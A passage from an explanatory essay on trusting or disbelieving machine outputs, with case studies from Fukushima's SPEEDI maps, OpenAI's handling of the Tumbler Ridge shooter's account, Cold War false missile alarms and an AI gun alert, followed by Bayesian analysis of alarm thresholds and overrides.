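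The independent commission set up by Japan's parliament was more sceptical, concluding that the forecasts were too uncertain to guide the first evacuation orders. In its view, the authorities had known about the system's limits before the accident and should have prepared a better network of radiation monitors.

The two inquiries were partly considering different decisions. The government needed to know how large the dose would be to draw an evacuation zone, and the maps could not show that. A mayor who had already decided to move people needed to choose between roads. Knowing the wind direction would help, but the choice still depended on when the release happened. Over several days, the hourly maps showed the plume pointing in many directions, including out to sea, and someone looking at them would not have known which hours mattered.

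The case for using the maps is much stronger for 15 March than for the first night, because by then there was better evidence about the timing of the release. At 9 a.m. instruments at the plant's main gate measured about 12 millisieverts an hour, a sign that a large release was under way. Together with that day's maps, this was a good reason to keep people away from the north-west, or indoors if they could not leave in time. In 2014 Japan's new nuclear regulator sided with the sceptics and decided to base evacuations on measured radiation, not on SPEEDI.

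### The flagged ChatGPT account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then attacked a secondary school. According to the Government of British Columbia (2026), eight people died, including an educator and five children, and 27 others were wounded. The attacker also died.

OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating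 policy* (2026) reports that staff had considered a referral and decided against it.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who plan an attack but don't mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI also discovered that the attacker had used a second account despite the ban.

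British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court on 21 September 2026. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the province accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product. The lawsuit's most serious allegation is that Altman and other leaders overruled members of the safety team who recommended contacting the police. This allegation appears in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*. The lawsuit attributes it to whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*.

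Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account but did not alert the police before the attack. DW reports that Altman apologised for not alerting them, and the province's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the company contacted the police after the shooting.

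The allegation that executives overruled their staff is not established. OpenAI says staff considered a referral, but a company can describe a decision as its staff's even if they disagreed among themselves. The conversations would show how specific the warning signs were. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, the company has refused to hand them over. It is also unknown what the police would have done with a referral in June 2025, or whether it would have prevented the attack the following February.

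### A threshold for action

The Tumbler Ridge case concerns the threshold for action more than disbelief. The automated system flagged the account for possibly breaking the rules on violence, but it did not predict a school shooting. The reviewers agreed with the flag and banned the account. According to the company, they judged the danger too uncertain or too distant to report. If the province's allegation is true, some staff thought the danger did justify a report, and the leaders applied a higher threshold.

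Whether the threshold was reasonable depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI flags and how many of those accounts' users become violent. As an invented example, suppose reviewers examine 10,000 such accounts a year and five of the users later attack someone. Referring every account would give the police 2,000 names for every attacker among them. A stricter rule that referred 100 accounts, including those of two attackers, would give the police 50 names for every attacker but miss the other three. Which rule is better depends on what the police can do with a name and on the harm to innocent people whose private conversations end up in a police file.

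The outcome of one case does not show how many accounts OpenAI flagged for violence or how many it referred to the police. The company's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US child-protection clearing house for the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, but those figures don't show this either.

The old criteria can still be criticised without those numbers. Reviewers who wait for a target, a method and a date will miss attackers who don't mention them, and users have no particular reason to give a chatbot such details. OpenAI accepted this when it changed the criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* raises the opposite concern, that automated systems can detect worrying signals without capturing the user's intent. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead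 of safety* (2026), objects to leaving the decision to companies and thinks the law should require them to report violent threats.

### Who held the result and who needed it

| | Antarctic ozone | Fukushima | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who held the result?** | NASA's satellite team | Ministries, regulators and the prefecture | OpenAI |
| **Who needed it?** | Other ozone researchers | Towns and evacuees | Possibly the police |
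| **Why did they not pass it on?** | A ground reading contradicted it | The release was unknown, and officials feared panic | It did not meet the company's threshold |
| **What independent check was available?** | Halley Bay's readings | Radiation measurements | Whatever the police knew or could find out |
| **What did the delay or silence cost?** | A few months at most | Some avoidable radiation exposure, of unknown size | Unknown |

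The people who held the results judged them by what their own organisations needed. NASA wanted a measurement it could defend in public, but the British team needed only to know that a satellite had recorded something odd in the same month. Japanese officials wanted estimates of radiation doses, but Namie's mayor could have used a forecast that showed only the plume's direction. OpenAI's reviewers looked for evidence of a plan in the conversations, but the police might have had other information about the same person that made a vague threat more worrying.

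The recipients could also have helped to test the results. If NASA had sent its map to the British Antarctic Survey in the summer of 1984, even marked as unconfirmed, comparing it with the Halley Bay readings would have exposed the South Pole error months earlier. At worst, sending the map would have caused some embarrassment among specialists.

Passing on the other two results carried more risk. A plume map for the wrong hour could have sent evacuees towards the radiation, and a mistaken referral could bring armed police to the home of someone writing a crime novel. These risks justify more care about what to share and with whom. They justify withholding SPEEDI's maps from the whole country on the first night more than withholding them from Namie's mayor on 15 March, when the ministry was using the maps to direct its own monitoring team.

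## Wrong machine outputs: when disbelief was right

People who disbelieve a machine are often right. Between 1960 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and the officers on duty decided the warnings were false. In two recent cases, an AI gun alert at an American school and a US intelligence report written with a chatbot, people also found the error, but an armed response still started.

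### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up strong echoes and reported a missile attack to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty of an attack as 99.9%. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on runways for orders.

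The echoes came from the Moon, which was rising over Norway. The radar was more powerful than its builders had expected, and they had not allowed for signals that travelled to the Moon and back.

The warning was implausible because it was incomplete. The computers showed no launch point for the objects and predicted no impact points, although a real missile has both, and NORAD's commander concluded that there was no attack. These details come from a television re-creation that Time reviewed, so they are less reliable than an inquiry's findings. The number of objects is also uncertain, since the re-creation had more than a hundred but Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions only dozens.

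The missing impact points were a flaw in the radar's own output, not an independent check. In many accounts, an officer at NORAD made such a check by asking where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was, and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The Soviet Union seemed unlikely to attack the United States while he was there, and no radar fault could have affected his whereabouts.

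A figure such as 99.9% covers only the explanations that the designers have considered, and they had not considered the Moon. The UNIVAC's odds of 100 to 1 had the same limitation, because they did not include the chance of a mistake in the program.

### A simulated attack, 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers indicated a mass missile attack. Ten fighter aircraft took off from three bases, and the alarm lasted about six minutes.

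The attack was a simulation that someone had accidentally fed into the live system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, by the US government's audit office (GAO), instead attributes the error to test data and notes that NORAD later built a separate site for testing software. A review board investigated for four months and ran its last test in February 1980, according to NORAD (1980).

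This warning was harder to reject on its content than the one from Thule, because it came from simulated data designed to resemble a real attack. Some officers were sceptical because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, but a surprise attack would come when people did not expect one. The better evidence came from staff at the radar sites, who told the warning centre that they saw no missiles. The simulated data had entered the system after the sensors, so they could not have affected what the radars showed.

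Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, later said that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence". It disturbed him that people handled them so complacently.

### A faulty chip, 1980

The best record of these alarms is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) to the US Senate's Armed Services Committee. They explain that the system used satellites to detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars to detect the missile itself some minutes later. Something that resembles a rocket on a heat sensor, such as a fire, is unlikely to resemble one on radar.

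NORAD analysed the sensor data and sent the results to three other command posts. For submarine-launched missiles, those posts also received data directly from the satellites and a radar, so their staff could compare it with NORAD's results.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

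Within minutes, staff at all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. They gave the senators three reasons:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. To test the lines, NORAD continuously transmitted a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

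The same equipment had failed on 28 May, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Jimmy Carter. That alert lasted six seconds, and staff recognised it at once as an anomaly. On 6 June, NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the fault when it recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Some precautions went ahead despite the disbelief. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater thought it was prudent to start the bombers' engines, since the crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and could easily switch the engines off again. They were more worried by the confusion after the data were found to be wrong. They asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack that came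 just after bad data.

### How many warnings there were

When the sensors detected something that might be a missile, duty officers at the four command posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater give these numbers:

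| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 3,703 routine conferences, an average of nearly seven a day, dealt with physical events that the sensors had detected and with changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings, so it would be misleading to call them false warnings of attack. The 147 conferences about possible threats, almost two a week, are a better measure of how often officers had to rule out an attack.

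Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned the simulated attack and the faulty chip. Another followed an alarm from a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, in October 1979, when a rocket body falling out of orbit looked like a submarine-launched missile. The fourth followed a Soviet training exercise in March 1980, in which submarines near the Kuril Islands launched four real missiles and the projected path of one seemed unusual.

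The officers were right every time they concluded that North America was not under attack. But no attack occurred in those 18 months, so someone who dismissed every warning without looking would have had the same record. The numbers show how much harmless material the officers handled, but not whether they would have recognised a real attack.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the data, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

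Petrov said afterwards that he had expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Operators who examined the satellite images could not see a missile, but the light was poor, so this was weak evidence.

Petrov had to report before ground radars, the strongest independent check, could support or contradict his judgment. The radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, several minutes later, and then showed none. He later said the chance that the warning was real was about 50-50 when he made his decision.

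Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, which are weaker evidence than the Senate report. He had no authority to launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so the claim often made in popular accounts that he prevented a nuclear war cannot be confirmed. The risk of war was probably greater than in 1979, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with the United States were very tense.

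### The gun alert at a Baltimore County school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, an AI product the school system uses to search security-camera images for guns, flagged him.

In the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a member of the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, and police drew their guns on Allen. According to CNN, he told a television station that he had wondered whether he was about to die.

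The reviewers caught the error 17 minutes before the police arrived. They looked at the images themselves, which checked the software but not the camera. The cancellation failed because the principal did not see it in time. According to the Baltimore Banner's summary of findings by Maryland's inspector general for education, the alert had gone to 15 people, ten of whom worked for the police. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the image, which could have hidden the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

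The school system's procedure gave the decision to its safety staff and sent the alert to principals only for information. But a principal who receives a picture of a possible gunman will probably want to act on it. Officers at the scene also had doubts, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, but by then they had already pointed their guns at the student.

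The cause of the alert is still unclear. A company spokesperson said the lighting made the bag look like a gun, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the software. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, who still thinks bias played a part, asked whether the principal would have reported white students.

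*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) reports that current and former students sued the school system, the county and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. The complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), alleges that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The cancellation at 7:06 suggests that they did have a protocol, but it is less certain that they had trained people to follow it. School officials told the inspector general that principals had received training in person, but supplied no attendance records.

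### The report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

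Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that officials found the error only shortly before the planned operation, when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. The officials examined the intelligence behind the report, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. CNN did not name the officials, and the accounts do not explain why they looked more closely at that point.

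Until then, this was a case of over-reliance. The standard format probably contributed by making a chatbot's answer look like an analyst's conclusion. Readers who do not know that a machine produced a claim cannot consider how that machine tends to fail. The check that worked was simple, and it would have worked just as well before takeoff.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. Other outlets repeated the story but had no separate information, so their reports do not confirm it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that CNN's sources also described similar earlier errors and a lack of common rules for catching them.

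### What a collection of failures cannot show

This history includes Three Mile Island, the Enbridge spill and Mount Salak because people rejected correct machine output in each case. These cases cannot show how often disbelief is a mistake, since it was a mistake in all of them. The false missile warnings add cases where disbelief was right, but the proportion of right to wrong disbelief still depends on which cases someone chose to include.

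Correct dismissals are especially easy to miss because they leave little record. NORAD kept no records of false data from computer faults before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such faults might occur two or three times a year. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* explains that the public did not know about the six-second alert of 28 May 1980 until researchers found the memo to Carter. Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Staff dismissed most of the others unnoticed, but the Kenwood alert became famous because the dismissal did not work.

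Hindsight also makes the correct signal look clearer than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked people how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in 1962 that the warning signs before Pearl Harbor seem obvious in hindsight, but at the time were mixed with a great deal of irrelevant and contradictory information. Lieutenant Tyler's board at Fort Shafter had plots all around the islands that morning, and it became clear which of them mattered only after the attack.

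Knowing the outcome can also make a lucky judgement look wise. Petrov distrusted a new system and thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. If the missiles had been real, an inquiry might have treated his reasons much as investigators treated the Superjet captain's remark about the database.

A policy can be good even if it led to a well-documented failure. Suppose a factory gets 1,000 alarms in ten years, and four are real. Each shutdown costs $100,000, and ignoring a real alarm causes a $10 million accident. The operators' policy could be to shut down for every alarm, or to dismiss the 950 that seem least plausible, one of which is real.

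| | Shut down for every alarm | Dismiss implausible alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Shutdowns for real alarms** | 4 | 3 |
| **Unnecessary shutdowns** | 996 | 47 |
| **Real alarms dismissed** | 0 | 1 |
| **Cost of shutdowns** | $100 million | $5 million |
| **Cost of accidents** | $0 | $10 million |
| **Total cost** | $100 million | $15 million |

The second policy costs $85 million less, but it leads to an accident and an inquiry. Investigators would find that the operators had received a correct alarm and explained it away. Nobody would investigate the first policy's 996 unnecessary shutdowns, which would appear in the accounts as an ordinary expense.

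Shutting down for every alarm becomes the better policy when an accident costs more than $95 million, and the Enbridge spill cost about eight times that.

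## When it is reasonable to disbelieve a surprising output

The factory in the last example saved money by dismissing most of its alarms, because few were real and shutdowns were expensive. The same reasoning applies to a single surprising output. The operator needs to estimate how likely the output is to be right, using Bayes' rule, and how much harm would come from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it.

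### How likely an alarm is to be right

Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.1%, and a system that monitors for it has a hit rate of 95%. The system also gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet occasions, when the event is absent. Over 100,000 occasions:

1. The event occurs 100 times, and the system reports 95 of them.
2. The other 99,900 occasions are quiet, but the system gives 999 false alarms.
3. That makes 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are right, or 8.7%.

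Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the share of quiet occasions with a false alarm, then:

Probability that an alarm is right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all occasions with both a real event and an alarm, and the denominator is the share with any alarm.

Someone who assumes that this alarm is false will be right 91% of the time. The alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of the event from 0.1% to 8.7%, while silence lowers it to about 0.005%.

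A better hit rate would hardly help, because even a system that caught every event would be right in only 9.1% of its alarms. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of quiet occasions would raise that figure to 49%. The base rate matters just as much. If the event were ten times as common, 49% of the alarms would be right, and if it were ten times rarer, only 0.9% would be. An operator who uses a base rate from the wrong source, as Enbridge's staff did, can therefore reach a very different conclusion about the same alarm.

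### When a probably false alarm deserves action

Let *F* be the loss from acting needlessly, *M* the loss from missing a real event, and *p* the probability that the event is real. The average loss is *pM* from ignoring the alarm and (1 − *p*)*F* from acting on it. Acting therefore leads to a smaller average loss when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a needless action, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. An alarm with an 8.7% chance of being right is probably false, but it deserves action because it is far above that threshold. It would deserve action as long as a miss did more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a needless action.

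The threshold calculated from the factory's figures is also about 1%. Only 0.1% of the alarms its operators dismissed were real, compared with 6% of those they acted on, so their policy was correct for both groups.

Medicine has a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula, with *H* in place of *F* and *B* in place of *M*. They also note that few doctors use it, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those doctors follow in practice.

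Some of that gap may come from the inputs. *M* should include only the loss that acting would prevent, so if acting would prevent half the damage, the threshold in the example roughly doubles, to 2%. People also weigh the two harms differently, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for patients who mind a treatment's side effects more than the disease. *F* can also be larger than it looks, because it should include the effect of each needless evacuation in making people slower to leave the next time.

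### What a second reading adds

Bayes' rule is easier to apply repeatedly with odds than with probabilities. Before the alarm, the odds that the event is real are 1 to 999. The alarm is 95 times more likely when the event is real than when it is not (95% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 95. If an independent check also comes out positive, and that result is 20 times more likely when the event is real, it multiplies the odds by another 20.

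| Evidence | Odds that the event is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| An alarm | 95 to 999 | 8.7% |
| An alarm, repeated by a sensor stuck on one answer | 95 to 999 | 8.7% |
| An alarm and one independent check | 1,900 to 999 | 66% |
| An alarm and two independent checks | 38,000 to 999 | 97% |

A repeated alarm adds no evidence if the fault is a stuck sensor, which would give the same reading again whether or not the event was real. With other faults, repetition can add evidence. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann analysed an instrument that either works perfectly or gives random answers, and found that a second report from the same instrument is sometimes better evidence than a report from a different one.

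In an invented example, a sensor has a 20% chance of working perfectly. Otherwise, it has a one in ten chance of reporting the event, whether or not the event happened. A single report multiplies the odds that the event happened by 3.5. If a second sensor of the same kind also reports the event, the combined multiplier is about 12. If the first sensor reports the event twice instead, and its faults are random each time, the multiplier is 26, because a sensor giving random answers would rarely report the event twice in a row. If a faulty sensor always repeats its first answer, the multiplier stays at 3.5.

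*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) showed that the usual preference for a different source returns when unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that both models treat an unreliable instrument's output as totally irrelevant, and offers a model without that assumption.

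The value of a second reading depends on how the instrument fails. Interference on a line may come and go, so another reading is a good test for it, but a melted thermocouple or a wrong setting in leak-detection software will probably produce the same error again. A repeated result is stronger evidence if someone has removed the suspected cause of error between readings. The leak alarms that returned after Enbridge's analyst had corrected the valve settings therefore deserved more attention than the earlier ones.

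### Surprise as evidence of a fault

People often distrust an instrument because its reading is strange, which is reasonable up to a point. For example, a temperature sensor might have a scale of 100 equal bands and be broken on one occasion in 1,000. When broken, it is equally likely to show any band. The true temperature is in the normal band half the time and in the highest band once in 100,000 occasions.

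If the sensor shows the normal band, the chance that it is broken falls to about 0.002%. If it shows the highest band, that reading alone raises the chance to about 50%, because broken sensors produce it about as often as real extremes do.

A reading in the highest band is hard to blame on a fault if broken sensors nearly always show zero, but it is much more suspicious if most of them show that band. So "the sensor could be broken" is a weak explanation until someone can name a fault that would produce this particular reading.

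The physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses an extreme case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). Soal and Bateman reported in 1954 that a Mrs Stewart guessed 9,410 out of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance alone should have given about 7,420. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy would have more than 100 nines after the decimal point. But Jaynes thought recording errors, a hidden mirror, selective reporting and fraud were all more plausible than telepathy to begin with, and any of them could have produced the score. A higher score would have made him more confident that an error or a trick, rather than telepathy, was responsible.

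Such disbelief can be reasonable and still wrong. Jaynes mentions that educated people once dismissed meteorites as folklore, until a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study. Other researchers also disbelieved Jaynes at first when he and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a method of analysing signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought a claim of a 50% improvement would have convinced people at once. He and Bretthorst won the doubters over by giving away their programs, so that anyone could run them on data of their own choosing. More results from the inventors would have been less convincing, because they would not have ruled out the doubters' explanation.

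### When doubt becomes circular

In the sensor example, the extreme reading made a fault about 500 times likelier and an extreme temperature about 50,000 times likelier, bringing the probability of each to roughly 50%. A person who concludes that the sensor is broken and the temperature is almost certainly normal has treated the reading as evidence of a fault but not of an extreme temperature.

The mistake grows if the person treats the suspected sensor fault as a known fact. The next odd reading then seems to come from a sensor with a history of bad readings, although nobody has checked any of them. Records can have the same flaw. Enbridge's analysts did not always verify their diagnoses of column separation, so some of the earlier cases that made the next diagnosis seem likely may have been guesses.

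MacCoun's (1998) review of research on biased judgement describes an experiment in which Lord and colleagues gave 48 students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Both groups rated the study that agreed with them more highly, whatever its method. The researchers objected to the students using the evidence "to bolster the very theory or belief" that had justified doubting it, but not to their doubts about surprising evidence. MacCoun also describes "skeptical processing", in which someone reads the evidence fairly but demands more of it because the conclusion is improbable. He considers this arguably defensible, though controversial.

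People seem to trust a source less after it says something surprising, even when they have no record of its errors. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, showed people claims such as a nurse's statement that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. In one experiment, unexpected claims lowered the speaker's perceived reliability, but a replication was inconclusive. In another, with 416 people, a neutral second claim scored about 0.6 points lower on a ten-point scale when the speaker's first claim had been unexpected rather than expected. The speakers were imaginary people, so the size of the effect may not carry over to machines. Collins and colleagues point out that unexpected claims are far more common than claims shown to be false, so this habit could do a lot of damage.

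Operators can detect circular doubt by counting the faults it requires. If a second sensor with separate wiring also shows the highest band, blaming the instruments means assuming that two unrelated faults happen to agree. The chance of that is one in ten billion, compared with one in 100,000 for a real extreme. The staff at Three Mile Island gave nearly every anomaly its own harmless cause, and each cause was more believable alone than all of them were together. A single cause that could affect all the instruments, such as a power failure, would be a better explanation than several separate ones, but it would usually leave other traces.

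Additional alarms do not always strengthen the evidence for a problem. Bovens and Hartmann found that if an instrument is probably unreliable, and unreliable instruments of that kind tend to give positive reports, a second positive report about something different can lower confidence in the hypothesis that both reports support. For example, if every light on a panel comes on at once, the panel may have an electrical fault.

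The best way to check an instrument without relying on the output in doubt is to test it on something with a known answer. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of testing an archaeological dating technique on objects that have their dates carved into them. The UNIVAC programmers could have done this with returns from earlier elections if they had had time. MacCoun reports a simpler remedy for bias, which Lord's group tested in 1985. Asking people how they would have judged a study with the opposite result eliminated their bias, while asking them to be unbiased did not. An operator can similarly ask whether they would have questioned the sensor's wiring if its reading had been normal.

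### Believing, checking, acting and passing on

An operator who thinks an alarm is probably false still has to decide whether to check it, act on it or tell someone else. These actions have different drawbacks, so each can be sensible at a different probability that the alarm is real.

Suppose that, for the 1,094 alarms in the first example, a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless action, and the independent check comes out positive for 95% of real events and 4.75% of false alarms. A positive result is then 20 times as likely for a real event as for a false alarm.

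| Response to every alarm | Needless actions | Misses | Total cost, in needless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Act at once | 999 | 0 | 999 |
| Check first, and act if the check is positive | 47.5 | 4.75 | 522, plus the cost of checking |

Checking first is the best response if the check is quick and easy. A negative result lowers the probability to about 0.5%, below the 1% threshold, so the operator does not need to act. A check that could not bring the probability below the threshold would waste time, because the operator would act whatever the result.

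Whether to check first depends on how much harm the delay would do. In this example, checking first is no longer the better choice if the wait would cause more than about 5% of the damage that acting at once would prevent. Enbridge would have lost almost nothing by waiting once the pipeline was off, but the pilots at Mount Salak needed to climb before they had decided whether to believe the warning.

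Pauker and Kassirer, who devised the doctors' rule, made the same distinction in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived a "testing" threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a higher "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two thresholds.

Passing on a surprising output with a label usually risks less than acting on it, so it can be reasonable even when the output is less likely to be correct. A useful label gives the original reading, the reasons for and against believing it, and any checks under way. At Three Mile Island, Porter passed on only the reasons against believing the reading.

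Labeling a report as doubtful has limits. A recipient who gets fifty such reports a day will stop reading them. The label can also get lost, as the cancellation of the gun alert in Baltimore County in effect was before the principal called for the police. When a report could bring armed officers to someone's door, passing it on is close to acting on it and should meet a similar threshold.

### Meehl's broken leg

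Besides finding an output improbable, an operator may have information that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, however accurate it has been.

It is reasonable to disbelieve a formula's output when you know a fact that is certain, nearly settles the question, and is not included in the formula. Radar site staff had such a fact in 1979 when they told NORAD that they could see no missiles. Lieutenant Tyler's bombers were real, but they did not settle the question. The Superjet captain was only guessing that there was a database error.

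Meehl and others replied that people far too often think they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula doesn't take into account. Suppose a formula is right in 85 cases out of 100, and a person knows such a fact in three of the 15 cases it gets wrong. Overriding it in those three cases raises the score to 88. But if the person also overrides it in 20 other cases that merely seem unusual, and the formula was right in 17 of them, the score drops to 74, which is worse than never overriding it. We would have to measure real overrides to know whether they resemble the three cases or the 20.

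A person who knows a decisive fact should override the formula, not average their own estimate with it. If the formula gives a 90% chance that the professor will go out, but his broken leg makes the chance nearly zero, averaging the two to get about 45% makes no sense. Yet people do tend to blend the two. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that found people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable.

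It may help if people know in advance what information the machine lacks. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection. The agency deliberately gave its algorithm only a family's history, with no explicit information about the current concerns. The workers had that information, and they and the algorithm complemented each other. The study suggests that this division of information may have contributed to the result, though the experiment did not test an algorithm that had all the data. A worker who disagreed with the algorithm could at least ask whether the reason lay in the family's history or in the current concerns, which the algorithm had not been given.

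## How often people override correct outputs in systems in use

Overrides are fairly easy to count because computer records usually include both the machine's recommendation and what the person did. It is much harder to find out which overrides were mistakes, because an override often prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him, nobody will ever know whether he would have come back to court.

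Ignoring the missing outcomes can give the wrong answer. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. A judge releases 80, eight of whom commit a new offence, and detains the other 20. The court's records can't show how many of those 20 would have offended if released. If ten would have, the judge spotted a dangerous group that the algorithm missed. If only two would have, the judge did no better than chance and detained 18 people who would not have offended.

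Hurricane forecasts do not have this problem, because a storm takes the same path whatever anyone predicts. Researchers studying medicine, courts, hiring and child protection have had to work around it, and their results depend partly on how well their methods do so.

### Computer prompts in breast screening

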